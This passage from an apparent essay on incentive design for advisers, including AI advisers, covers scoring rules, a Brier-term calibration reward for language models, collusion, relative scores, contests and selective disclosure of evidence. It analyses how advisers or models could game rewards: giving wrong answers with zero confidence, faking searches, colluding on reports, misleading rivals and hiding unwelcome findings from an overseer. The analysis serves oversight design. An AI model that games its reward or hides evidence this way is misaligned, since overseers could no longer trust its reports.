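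For a quantity that can take any value, such as the number of deaths the tool prevented, the best rule can be much cruder. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes a 2026 paper by Wu in which the adviser chooses how precise its evidence will be and payments are capped. In that setting, the rule that produces the most precise evidence pays the maximum if the report is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise.

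### When the adviser learns as it goes

A V-shaped rule gives the adviser the most reason to search when its belief is at the bend, but searching moves the belief away from it. In *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, Li and Libgober (2023) ask whether the overseer should change the terms as the adviser works. In each period, their adviser decides whether to make the effort of another search, which may turn up a significant finding or nothing. The overseer sees neither the effort nor the findings. The reward is an endorsement of fixed value, which the adviser receives with a probability that depends on its reports and the outcome. The overseer wants the adviser to search for as many periods as possible.

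Suppose the adviser goes through the records month by month looking for a patient the tool missed. Each clean month makes it more confident in the tool. Changing the terms as its confidence grows can weaken its incentive to search, because the adviser takes future payments into account from the start. If the committee cuts the reward for a result that has become more likely, later months are worth less to the adviser, and it has less reason to begin. If the committee raises the reward over time for an adviser who reports finding nothing, the adviser can sit idle, claim to have searched and collect more.

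Li and Libgober show that a single final forecast, scored by one fixed rule, is enough in three situations: when finding nothing leaves the adviser's belief unchanged, when any significant finding settles the question, and when significant findings can support only one answer, as when the adviser looks only for missed patients. Outside these cases, the committee may need reports along the way and terms that depend on their timing. For example, the records might contain both striking successes and striking failures, neither of which settles whether the tool did more good than harm.

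Li and Libgober find that even a fixed rule may have to differ from the one for a single search, by offering a middle option that pays something whether or not the prediction is right. Logs of an AI adviser's queries would remove part of the secrecy in their model, but the committee would still have to rely on the adviser to report how those queries had changed its forecast.

### An adviser who dislikes risk

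All these results assume an adviser who cares only about average pay. Many people would accept a lower average to avoid a bad outcome, and for them the Brier score may no longer be proper. Liu and Saona give the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, an honest forecast earns 0.94 if the project succeeds and 0.44 if it fails, for an average of 0.81. A forecast of 0.5 earns 0.75 either way. A sufficiently cautious analyst prefers the certain payment and reports 0.5, even after doing research that pointed to 0.75.

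Liu and Saona keep the one-search decision and the payments between 0 and 1, but assume the adviser is risk-averse, to a known degree that doesn't depend on its wealth. They again look for the rule that makes the adviser willing to search at the highest cost. For a yes-or-no question, the best rule still has its bend at the starting belief. The payments depend on that belief and on how risk-averse the adviser is, but not on what the search might show.

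The overseer often won't know how cautious an adviser is. Apart from rules that ignore the forecast, the only rules that keep advisers honest however cautious they are pay a higher amount when the finding the adviser called more likely occurs and a lower amount when it doesn't. The right-guess rule is one of these, but its incentive to search still depends on the adviser's caution. A search that gives the right sign 75% of the time is worth 0.25 to an adviser who doesn't mind risk and about 0.26 to a moderately cautious one, because it also makes the payment safer. It is worth almost nothing to an extremely cautious adviser, who considers only the worst case, which is a wrong guess with or without the search.

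An overseer can use a lottery to get exact probabilities from cautious people, offering a fixed prize and using the Brier score as the chance of winning it. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one then does best by reporting honestly. Liu and Saona attribute the general result to Lambert.

Training a language model to maximise its average score creates no comparable incentive to shift its forecasts towards 0.5. Ye and colleagues found that GRPO distorts forecasts in the opposite direction, towards certainty.

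### A language model that scores its own answers

In the hospital example, the committee sets the question and the adviser supplies a probability. Researchers more often train language models to give their own answer and then state how likely it is to be right. This gives the model a new way to exploit the score. If the reward were the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect 1 by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. An honest attempt with a 90% chance of being right would score only 0.91 on average.

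*Beyond Binary Rewards* avoids this by keeping the reward of 1 for an answer checked as correct and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracting the squared difference between that reward and the model's stated confidence. The expected penalty is smallest when the model states its true chance p of being right, which makes its expected reward p − p(1 − p), or p². The model therefore does best to give the answer most likely to be right and report its confidence honestly.

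The same approach fails with the logarithmic rule, because the penalty for honest uncertainty can be greater than the reward for answering well. With natural logarithms, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right would score higher on average by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues prove that the approach can be made to work with any proper rule whose scores are suitably limited.

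The Brier term should also encourage search. In the two-search example, a model rewarded only for correct answers gains nothing from the second search, but with the Brier term it gains about 0.042. The second search shows the model when its answer is doubtful, even though it doesn't improve the answer on average.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs per question, which included both necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest. They then tested the trained models on similar questions and on six other datasets, which included trivia, mathematics and science.

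The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence, so zero is best.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Checked answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
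| Checked answers and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the Brier term lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error. The model trained only on checked answers was right 63% of the time, and its calibration error was 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. When Damani and colleagues trained models on mathematics instead, the Brier term cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with nearly the same accuracy.

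The average gap of 0.21 on the unfamiliar sets is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. A committee that relied on such a model for a new kind of question would have to check the model's confidence against cases with known answers.

A low calibration error also doesn't mean that the model's confidence is higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones. A model that was right 62% of the time and always gave 62% as its confidence would have no calibration error. The trained model's average squared error was 0.21, only slightly lower than the constant forecast's, which would be about 0.24, even though two-thirds of the questions had necessary paragraphs missing.

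Damani and colleagues also trained a second model solely to judge the first one's answers. This reduced calibration error to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets, but the approach requires training and running two models. An overseer who can't retrain an adviser could therefore get most of the improvement from a separate checker.

### Whether the scoring rule made models search

The HotpotQA experiment can't show whether the Brier term made the model look for more evidence, because the model was given every paragraph at the start. The closest measure of effort is the length of its responses in tokens, the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time. The model trained with the Brier term used 249 tokens on average, compared with 92 for the model trained only on checked answers. Most of the extra text analysed how uncertain the answer was, which made the model's reported confidence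 better calibrated but barely affected its accuracy. When Damani and colleagues told the model to skip that analysis, it used 113 tokens, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its accuracy went from 62.1% to 61.7%.

They also asked the model trained only on checked answers to analyse its uncertainty. It then wrote 224 tokens, but its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. So most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from longer reasoning alone. In Ye and colleagues' terms, the experiment shows that a scoring rule can narrow the reporting gap, but it provides little evidence about the information gap.

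The web-searching forecaster that Afifi and colleagues trained on settled Polymarket questions is closer to the hospital's adviser, because it has to decide what to look up. A useful search should raise its Brier score, but the effect of one extra search may be hard to detect in training. In the two-search example, the second search raises the average score by 0.042, while individual scores after one search have a standard deviation of 0.24. The difference in averages would reach twice its standard error only after about 200 attempts with one search and 200 with two. Multiplying the reward doesn't help, because it multiplies the noise by the same factor.

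Such a forecaster could score better by finding better pages or by making better use of the same pages. To tell these apart, a developer could train one copy of a model on the Brier score and another on correct guesses, with the same search tool and the same penalty for each query. The developer could then give a third model the pages each copy found and compare the forecasts it makes from each set.

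## Several experts paid when the facts confirm them

An overseer who hears from only one adviser can't easily tell a thorough search from a lucky guess. An overseer with two advisers can also compare their reports. In *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise*, Gromb and Martimort (2007) ask whether an overseer who wants two searches should hire one adviser to do both or two advisers to do one each. The advisers earn money when a project turns out as they predicted. Hiring two is much cheaper, unless the advisers can make secret deals both with each other and with the overseer.

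In the hospital's case, the project is to expand the tool to every ward, and the expansion would either succeed or fail. If the committee decides against it, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. The advisers have no stake in the decision and can't pay fines. Unlike advocates with hard evidence, they can invent their findings, so an adviser that never searched can still claim a result.

### Paying for one search

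Suppose expanding the tool has a 0.4 chance of success. A search costs the adviser 1 and gives a good or bad sign, which is right 80% of the time. A good sign raises the chance of success to 0.73, and a bad one lowers it to 0.14. The committee will expand the tool only after a good sign.

The cheapest contract pays 6.94 if the adviser recommends expansion and it succeeds, nothing if it fails, and 2.78 if the adviser recommends against expanding. An adviser that doesn't search can collect 2.78 by recommending against expansion, and it expects the same amount (0.4 × 6.94) if it recommends expansion blindly. An adviser that searches has a 32% chance of recommending an expansion that succeeds and a 56% chance of finding a bad sign, so it expects 3.78 and keeps 2.78 after its costs. The adviser is therefore only just willing to search, even though its rent is nearly three times the cost of searching.

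The committee has to pay for bad news, or no adviser would deliver any, but it can't check whether the bad news was right. In general the rent is

ψ / [(1 − ν)(2θ − 1)],

where ψ is the cost of a search, ν is the starting chance of success, and θ is how often the sign is right. The rent rises with ν because a good sign becomes easier to guess. It also rises as signs become less reliable. If they were right only 60% of the time, the rent would be 8.33.

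### Why one adviser resists a second search

Now suppose the committee will expand the tool only if two independent signs are both good. If they conflict, the chance of success returns to 0.4, which is too low.

Doubling the payments to 13.89 and 5.56 doesn't give an adviser a reason to do both searches. If it does both, its expected payment is 7.56 before costs. If it does one and claims that the second agreed, its expected payment is the same and it saves the second search's cost of 1. The second search could change its advice only by contradicting the first, but then the chance of success would return to 0.4, where both recommendations earn the same. A second sign was worthless under the right-guess rule for the same reason.

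The committee must therefore make it more profitable to advise against expansion when the signs conflict. The cheapest way is to pay 26.04 for a successful expansion and 16.67 for advice against one. But an adviser could then collect 16.67 by advising against expansion without searching, so an honest adviser must also be left with that much after the cost of searching. Gromb and Martimort attribute 2.78 of this rent to the first search and 13.89 to the second.

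The committee may settle for one search. If it could observe the adviser's work and pay only the cost, a second search would be worthwhile whenever expanding based on the starting odds would lose the hospital at least 6.25 on average. With the extra rent, that loss would have to be at least 93. The rent is lower if the adviser searches step by step, because the first bad sign is enough to decide the question. The adviser then needs a rent of only 6.11 for the second search, though that is still more than twice the rent for the first.

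### Two advisers who check each other

Two advisers can each do one search without hearing from the other. The committee pays each of them 6.08 if both recommend expansion and it succeeds, 3.47 if both advise against it, and nothing if they disagree. Each adviser keeps a rent of 1.94, or 3.89 in total, while one adviser doing both searches would keep 16.67.

The saving comes from comparing advice not to expand with the other adviser's report, since the committee has no outcome to check it against. An adviser that has found a bad sign has a 71% chance of matching a colleague who also searched, while one that advises against expansion without searching has a 56% chance.

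This contract rewards agreement, whereas under Dewatripont and Tirole's contract each advocate hopes the other finds nothing. Azrieli (2019), in *Monitoring experts*, points out that their overseer couldn't use agreement as a test, because each advocate investigates a separate question. In his model, advisers investigate the same question, but the overseer never sees the outcome and can pay only for matching reports. An adviser then becomes cheaper to hire as its colleague becomes more careful. Azrieli also finds that it can be worth hiring an adviser just to check another. If one is right 7/8 of the time, the other 5/8, and the starting odds are even, the weaker report never reverses the stronger one. Yet this pair is more informative than two advisers who are each right 3/4 of the time.

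### Secret deals

The table shows the total rent the committee must leave to two advisers so that various secret deals are unprofitable. A single adviser who does both searches keeps 16.67 in every case.

| Possible deals | Total rent for two advisers |
|---|---|
| None | 3.89 |
| The committee bribes one adviser | 5.56 |
| The advisers agree beforehand not to search | 8.06 |
| The advisers agree on their reports after searching | 11.49 |
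| The advisers agree on their reports, and the committee bribes one adviser | 27.78 |

The committee may be tempted to cheat when both advisers oppose expansion, because it then owes them 6.94. It could offer one of them slightly more than 3.47 to change its report, then refuse to pay the other because the reports conflict, and still not expand the tool. If the committee can't commit to publishing the reports, each adviser's pay can't depend on the other's report, and the rent rises to that of two separate one-search contracts.

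Advisers can avoid work without talking to each other. If B always advises against expansion, A does best to do the same, because disagreement earns nothing. Each collects 3.47 for no work, compared with 1.94 after costs for an honest search. The committee can prevent this by paying A nothing when both advise against expansion and a token amount when A alone recommends it, but A's rent then rises to 6.11. Azrieli shows that when the outcome is never available, no contract can rule out an agreement to do nothing.

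Advisers who have searched can still collude on what to report. If one has a good sign and the other a bad one, honest reports earn them nothing. If both instead advise against expansion, they collect 6.94 between them. The committee makes the same decision, but the advisers avoid the penalty that gave them a reason to search. To prevent this, the committee must pay the same total whenever it doesn't expand the tool, whatever they report. Two advisers still cost less than one in this example, but by Gromb and Martimort's formula they would cost more if signs were right less than about 68% of the time.

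If both kinds of deal are possible, pay can depend only on whether the expansion succeeded, failed or never happened. An adviser's search then affects its pay only if its colleague found a good sign. Each adviser is in the same position as a single adviser considering a second search, and each needs a rent of 13.89. A single adviser needs that much for only one of its two searches, so hiring one adviser becomes cheaper.

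This reversal holds only if nobody learns how a rejected project would have gone. If the committee can always find out, it can pay 4.17 for correctly predicting success and 2.78 for correctly predicting failure. Two advisers then keep 3.33 in total, while one adviser doing both searches keeps 10. Occasional checks are enough if the committee raises the payments to match. Gromb and Martimort find that two advisers are cheaper under every form of collusion they consider, because neither adviser's pay depends on the other's report. The hospital has such a check in the clinical review of the past year, which clinicians will carry out whatever the committee decides.

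They don't consider a deal in which one adviser searches and both report its result. Such a deal would raise the pair's net pay under these separate contracts from 3.33 to 4.33. After two good reports, the committee would put the chance of success at 0.91, although the evidence supports only 0.73. AI advisers that share a store of search results could both report the same result without any deal.

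### Separate, shared and relative scores

None of these contracts makes the advisers opponents. To see whether accuracy pay can do so, suppose again that each adviser states a probability that the review will favour the tool. Each starts at 0.5 and can do one search, which gives an independent sign that is right 80% of the time. The committee can turn their Brier scores into pay in three ways:

- A separate score pays each adviser for its own forecast.
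- A shared score pays both advisers for the committee's final forecast, which combines their reports.
- A relative score pays each adviser its own score minus the other's.

The table shows what A can expect to gain, before costs, by searching or by telling B what it found. The last column assumes that B hasn't searched and that the committee will receive A's finding anyway.

| Pay | A searches, B doesn't | A searches, B does too | A tells B its finding |
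|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Shared | 0.09 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Relative | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.09 |

Shared scores encourage free-riding. Suppose a search costs 0.06. If B searches, a search by A would add 0.042 to each adviser's pay, or 0.084 in total. That exceeds the cost, but A would bear all of it and receive only half the benefit, so A leaves the work to B. The committee could fix this by doubling the payments. However, shared scores also give each adviser a reason to point out its colleague's mistakes that would otherwise reach the committee.

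Separate scores avoid free-riding only if the advisers work independently. If A can read B's findings before deciding whether to search, A's own search is again worth only 0.042.

*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) develops the relative scheme, which subtracts the average payment to the other forecasters from each forecaster's payment. With two advisers, A and B, A can't change B's score before the subtraction by altering its own forecast, so A still does best to report honestly. The final payments add up to zero, which makes the advisers' interests exactly opposed. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* (Johnstone, 2007) describes the forecasters as sharing a preset pool. If the committee put in 1 for each adviser, neither would ever owe money.

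Under this scheme, each adviser expects to beat the other by the square of the gap between their forecasts. If A puts the probability at 0.8 and B puts it at 0.4, each expects to gain 0.16, though only one of them can. A therefore loses money on average by sharing evidence that would bring B closer to its own view. A would even gain by misleading B. If it talked B down to 0.2, its expected gain would rise to 0.36.

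The committee gets less from this opposition than it gets from advocates. Under verdict pay, A earns more by exposing B's mistake to the committee, but under relative scores A earns more if B's forecast keeps the mistake, and gains nothing by pointing it out once the forecasts are final. The committee also can't tell how to combine two forecasts of 0.8 without knowing what they are based on. If they come from independent signs, the combined probability should be 0.94, but if both advisers read the same incident report, it should be 0.8. The committee can ask each adviser to submit its evidence under seal with its forecast. A loses nothing by disclosing its evidence this way, because B can't read it before submitting its own forecast.

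Sealed reports have a drawback when findings make sense only together. *The organization of expertise in the presence of communication* (Roldán, 2012) gives the example of two spies, one reading intercepted letters and the other studying border records. A name may mean nothing until it appears in both. In Roldán's model, letting the experts talk makes their signals more accurate but also allows them to collude.

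Roldán finds that if the advisers have much to learn from each other, the overseer should let them talk before they decide whether to search. In that case, an adviser that sees the other idle will stop too, so neither can leave the searching to the other. If they have little to learn from each other, one may carry on alone while the other does nothing, so the overseer should keep them apart or delay their contact for as long as possible.

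### Agreeing on a false number

*Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) shows that, under every strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no question, advisers who are scored separately can profit by hiding a disagreement.

In the earlier example, A and B believed the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.4, and gained 0.08 between them by both reporting 0.6. If the review favours the tool, the false report costs A 0.12 and earns B 0.20. If it doesn't, the false report earns A 0.28 and costs B 0.20. The advisers can split the 0.08 evenly if B pays A 0.16 after a favourable review and A pays B 0.24 after an unfavourable one. Each is then 0.04 better off either way, so even a very cautious adviser would accept.

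Under the Brier score, the joint gain is the sum of the squared distances that the two forecasts move, here 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Advisers at 0.4 and 0.6 gain only 0.02 by both reporting the midpoint, while advisers at 0.2 and 0.8 gain 0.18. The deal pays best when the disagreement is largest, which is when the committee has most reason to ask about its causes. If the committee would only have averaged the two forecasts, it still gets the right average and loses only money. Under the logarithmic rule, the advisers can secure a gain by both reporting about 0.62, which gives the committee the wrong average as well.

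Chun and Shachter point out that an intermediary could make this profit without the forecasters' knowledge. A web portal could collect their forecasts, submit the average under each forecaster's name, and pay each forecaster what their own forecast would have earned. A company that supplies a hospital with several AI advisers could do the same.

With only two advisers, relative scores remove the gain, because the two payments always add up to zero. With three, A and B can still profit at the expense of the third, C. When they raise their joint Brier score by 0.08, their relative scores rise by 0.04 in total and C's falls by 0.04. Chun and Shachter find that in a large group of equally weighted forecasters, the most profitable coalition contains half of them.

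They doubted that any strictly proper scheme could rule out these guaranteed profits. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) presents one that does so if every forecast stays at least a set distance from 0 and 1, though it can require very large payments. The paper also presents schemes that don't limit the forecasts, but their guarantee of honesty is weaker.

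Neyman and Roughgarden then showed in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) that a scheme can be strictly proper and rule out guaranteed profits without limiting the forecasts experts can give. Under their schemes, a coalition's total pay depends only on the average of its members' forecasts, so the members gain nothing by hiding their differences. If they change the average, they lose money under at least one outcome.

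These schemes don't rule out deals that the advisers merely expect to be profitable. Suppose A thinks the probability is 0.8, B thinks it is 0.4, and each is scored relative to the other. If A reports 1 and B reports 0, A expects to gain 0.60 and B expects to gain 0.20, compared with 0.16 each for honest forecasts. In effect, they have placed a larger bet against each other, and the committee receives two forecasts stated with a certainty that neither adviser has. This deal is harder to keep, because each adviser would expect to gain even more by secretly returning to its honest forecast.

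### Prizes for the best forecast

Relative scores reward honesty because A's pay rises by the same amount as its own score. A prize for the best score changes this, because winning narrowly pays as much as winning by a wide margin.

Suppose two advisers, A and B, both believe there is a 70% chance that the review will favour the tool, and the more accurate forecast wins the whole prize. If B reports 0.7, A can report 0.71 and win whenever the review favours the tool. This gives A a 70% chance of winning, rather than the 50% it would get by matching B. B has the same reason to report a higher number than A, so both end up reporting 1.

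With more contestants, some do best to report the opposite of what they believe. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe 0.7 and 99 of them report 1. The last forecaster expects 0.7% of the prize from also reporting 1, but 30% from reporting 0. No one gains by switching once 70 report 1 and 30 report 0, since each then expects 1% of the prize. An overseer who averages all 100 forecasts gets exactly 0.7, but would learn almost nothing from any single forecast.

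A contest can still give advisers a strong reason to search. Suppose advisers A and B both start with a probability of 0.5, and each can search for a signal that is right 80% of the time. If B searches and both report 0 or 1, A wins on average 50% of the prize by searching and 35% by guessing, so searching is worth 15% of the prize to A. If the committee instead divided the same money by relative scores, without letting either adviser owe anything, searching would be worth 4.5% of the prize.

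Forecasters may compete even when the overseer offers no prize. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) study forecasters who receive a proper score but also want to do better than a rival. These forecasters typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, so even well-calibrated ones look overconfident. An overseer who understands their motives can correct for the exaggeration. Lichtendahl and Winkler also propose joint scoring rules, which are strictly proper and encourage forecasters to cooperate by sharing business among them.

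Choosing AI advisers by their rank on a test can favour exaggeration even if no model is trying to win. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a model that forecasts 1 has a 70% chance of outscoring one that forecasts 0.7 on a single question. Over ten such independent questions, the first model's chance of finishing ahead falls to about 15%. A developer who picks models this way therefore needs a long test, especially when comparing many models, because an overconfident one may come first by luck.

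## An adviser who can keep evidence back

An adviser can have reasons to search for evidence, and to hide it, even if nobody pays it to do either. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study an overseer who can't make pay depend on the adviser's evidence or effort. The adviser wants the right decision but disagrees with the overseer from the start about what that probably is. They find that greater disagreement makes the adviser search harder and reveal less of what it finds.

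### A difference of opinion

Suppose the hospital committee must set next year's budget for the tool. Let ω be the change from this year's budget, in millions, that would turn out best. The committee's belief about ω is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The adviser is more optimistic, so its belief has the same variance but a mean of µ = 1. Each side knows the other's belief. If the committee changes the budget by a, both lose (a − ω)², so they would agree on the budget if they knew ω.

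The adviser chooses the probability p that its search succeeds, at a cost c(p) that rises more and more steeply. A successful search produces a signal s, which equals ω plus a random error. The signal is hard evidence, so the adviser can hide it but not alter it. A failed search produces no signal, and the adviser can't prove that the search failed.

Both sides give the signal the same weight, ρ = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ₁²), where σ₀² is the variance of their beliefs and σ₁² is the variance of the error. After seeing s, the committee would change the budget by ρs, while the adviser would prefer a change of ρs + (1 − ρ)µ. If both variances are 1, ρ is one half, and the evidence reduces their disagreement from 1 to 0.5.

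### Which signals the adviser withholds

Let B = (1 − ρ)µ be the disagreement that remains after both sides have seen a signal, and let a be the budget change the committee makes when the adviser shows nothing. If the adviser shows its signal, the budget ends up B away from what it wants. It therefore hides the signal when silence would bring the budget closer than that, which happens when

(a − 2B)/ρ ≤ s ≤ a/ρ.

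The committee anticipates this. When the adviser is silent, the search may have failed, in which case the best change is still 0, or the adviser may be hiding a signal in this range. If p is 0.5, the committee puts the chance of a hidden signal at about 27%, and such a signal would on average justify a cut of 0.55. The committee therefore cuts by about 0.15 when the adviser is silent, and the adviser hides signals between −2.29 and −0.29.

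| Signal | Budget change if shown | Change the adviser wants | Gap if shown | Gap if hidden | Adviser's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1.50 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 | Show |
| −1 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Hide |
| −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Show |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.15 | Show |

The adviser shows very bad news because it believes the news too and doesn't want the hospital to waste money. An advocate under verdict pay would hide that news. The adviser also shows slightly bad news, because the committee would assume something worse if the adviser stayed silent. The only news it hides is moderately bad news, because showing it would lead the committee to cut more than the adviser thinks wise.

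The committee becomes more suspicious of silence as p rises, since a good searcher is less likely to have found nothing. But it may not know how much the adviser has searched. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), a sender publicly commits to one experiment, then can privately run more and disclose only some of the results. If each search of the alert logs has a 10% chance of favouring the tool by luck, an adviser who runs ten has a 65% chance of finding at least one favourable result. Dai and colleagues find that this freedom can hurt the sender. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender would be tempted to run them, the sender does worse than if it could commit to running none. An AI adviser can easily run many such searches, so letting the committee see its query logs may help the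 adviser as well as the committee.

### Persuasion and suspicion

The adviser in the budget example gains from a signal in several ways. One is that the signal reduces its uncertainty about ω. This reduction is worth 0.50, and would be worth the same to an adviser who agreed with the committee.

The adviser also expects to persuade the committee, because it expects the evidence to support its view, although the committee doesn't expect to change its mind in any particular direction. Without evidence, the adviser expects the budget to be off by 1 on average. With evidence, it expects the gap to shrink to 0.5. Since losses are squared, this reduces the loss by 1² − 0.5² = 0.75.

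The last reason is to avoid the committee's suspicion. If the adviser reports nothing, the committee cuts the budget by 0.15, which widens the gap the adviser expects from 1 to 1.15. Avoiding this is worth another 0.31. The option to hide an unwelcome signal adds about 0.03, so finding a signal is worth 1.59 to this adviser, compared with 0.50 to one who shares the committee's opinion.

Suppose each adviser chooses a success probability in proportion to what a signal is worth to it, and the optimist chooses 0.5. The like-minded adviser then chooses about 0.16. The committee's average squared error is 1 with no evidence, 0.92 with the like-minded adviser, and 0.80 with the optimist. If the optimist hid nothing, the error would be 0.75. Withholding therefore adds 0.05 to the error, but the optimist's extra search reduces it by 0.17.

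This won't hold for every cost and every degree of disagreement, but Che and Kartik prove that some disagreement is always better than none. When µ is small, the gain from persuasion grows with µ². The range of hidden signals grows with µ and the harm from hiding each one grows with µ², so the total loss grows with µ³, which shrinks faster than µ² as µ approaches zero. If µ is 0.1 in the example, the extra effort is worth about 40 times what the committee loses from hidden signals.

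They offer little evidence outside the model. They mention a simple regression in which US Supreme Court majority opinions tended to be longer when more judges dissented. The judges may have worked harder to persuade, but cases that divide a court may also take longer to explain.

### Opinions and interests

The adviser in this model isn't paid. Disagreement is its reason to search, as verdict pay is an advocate's. But an adviser with a different opinion expects the evidence to support its view, while one who simply wants a larger budget may not.

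Suppose the adviser agrees with the committee about the likely value of ω but always wants to spend 1 more than is best for the hospital. If the committee sees every signal, this preference gives the adviser no extra reason to search, because the adviser expects the evidence to leave the budget unchanged on average. If the adviser can hide signals, its only reason to search harder is to avoid suspicion. In one of Che and Kartik's numerical examples, a small bias of this kind leaves the overseer worse off than an unbiased adviser would. The overseer does better with the biased adviser only once the bias exceeds about 1.4, roughly twice the standard deviation of the overseer's beliefs.

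Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates also have interests but no opinions, yet they search for evidence. They earn nothing when the committee changes nothing, so evidence can only help them. But evidence can hurt an adviser who wants more spending, because a budget can go down as well as up. A developer should therefore expect less searching from a model rewarded in proportion to a budget than from one rewarded only for winning a change.

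The overseer can also combine an adviser's opinions and interests so that they offset each other. An optimistic adviser who expects ω to be 1, but always prefers to spend 0.5 less than is best, wants the same budget as the committee after any signal, so it hides nothing. A signal is worth 0.75 to this adviser, still more than the 0.50 it would be worth to a like-minded one.

These incentives depend on the committee making the decision itself. If the optimist could set the budget, it would have no one left to persuade, and a signal would again be worth only 0.50. Che and Kartik call this complacency. The incentives also weaken if the committee dismisses surprising evidence, because an adviser with an extreme opinion expects the committee to ignore much of what the adviser finds.

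### Rivals who know the facts

A second adviser can bring out evidence that the first would hide. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. Competition may be unnecessary if the overseer is well informed and sceptical. If the overseer is neither, competition isn't generally enough, but it works if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

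Suppose the tool missed between 0 and 10 deaths last year. Adviser A knows the number, can prove it, and wants the committee to think it is low. A sceptical committee can treat A's silence as an admission of 10 deaths. A will then reveal any lower number, so the committee learns the truth from A alone. This fails if the committee doesn't know that A has counted the deaths, or doesn't realise that A wants the number to seem low. A less wary committee might assume there were 4 deaths if A says nothing.

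A second adviser, B, also knows the number and wants the committee to think it is high. B shows the number if it is 7, and A shows it if it is 2. Either way, the committee learns the number without having to interpret anyone's silence. Milgrom and Roberts wrote in an earlier abstract that opposed interests reduce the overseer's need for knowledge and sophistication.

The argument requires that, for each important fact, somebody has it, gains by showing it, and can prove it. Gentzkow and Kamenica, economists who study competition between persuaders, describe the result in similar terms, saying that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

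The party who would gain from a fact may not have found it. In *Decision Rules and Information Provision*, Iossa and Palumbo (2002) give each of two opposed parties one search, which finds proof of the truth with some fixed probability. If that probability is 60%, the committee learns the truth 60% of the time, because only one of the parties wants to show it. An honest investigator who made both searches would find and report the truth 84% of the time. This comparison assumes that the investigator is honest and makes the effort, but a committee deciding how to pay can't assume either.

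Whether a party gains from showing a fact can depend on how it is paid. Suppose the committee is about to expand the tool, and B finds evidence that would persuade it to change nothing. If B earns money only when the committee withdraws the tool, B gains nothing by showing the evidence. Under the constant-sum payments r and 1 − r, showing it would raise B's pay from 0 to one half. Constant-sum pay therefore gives one advocate a reason to disclose any fact that would move the decision, even if this scheme costs more than paying only for a change.

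B may also be unable to prove what it knows. If B learns in conversation that nurses routinely mute the alarms, but no record shows this, A can deny it. The committee must then decide whether to believe A or B, and Milgrom and Roberts's result no longer applies.

The order in which the committee hears its advisers may also matter. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that, when advisers have opposed interests, consulting them in public, one after the other, is the only arrangement that is efficient, robust to collusion and minimal. Efficient here means that everyone ends up as well off as if the facts had been known from the start.

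Adding rival advisers doesn't always increase disclosure. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), people with different opinions each expect better evidence to bring the other closer to their own view, on average. So if A expects B to inform the committee, A may expect B's evidence to move the committee some way towards A's view. A then has less reason to show a file if it must first spend hours removing patients' names. If B reasons the same way, the committee can end up knowing less than it would have learned from one adviser. When hiding evidence is the burdensome part, the same expectation makes A disclose more, because it has less to gain by hiding.

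### The burden of proof

If both advocates are silent, the committee still has to decide, and a good rule for these cases can make up for some of the missing evidence. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, hearing the parties is strictly better, because the arbitrator can then choose which party has the burden of proof.

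In a simpler example than Shin's model, the tool is equally likely to be good or bad. A, who argues for the tool, works for the manufacturer and can find proof of whether it is good or bad 90% of the time. B, who argues against it, has fewer records and finds proof only 30% of the time. Each adviser shows the proof only if it helps their side.

A and B are both silent if the tool is good and A found nothing, which happens in 5% of all cases, or if the tool is bad and B found nothing, which happens in 35%. The committee should treat silence as a sign that the tool is bad, which will be wrong in 5% of all cases. If it put the burden of proof on B instead, treating silence as a sign that the tool is good, it would be wrong in 35%. An investigator who finds proof 60% of the time, the average of the two, would have to guess in the remaining cases and would be wrong in 20% of all cases.

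An earlier version, which Shin circulated in 1996, attributes the advantage to increasing returns from a party's information. In the example, suppose B finds proof 60% of the time. Raising A's chance of finding proof from 30% to 60% doesn't reduce the committee's errors at all, but raising it from 60% to 90% cuts them from 20% to 5%. A lone investigator's errors fall by the same amount for each percentage point added to the chance of finding proof.

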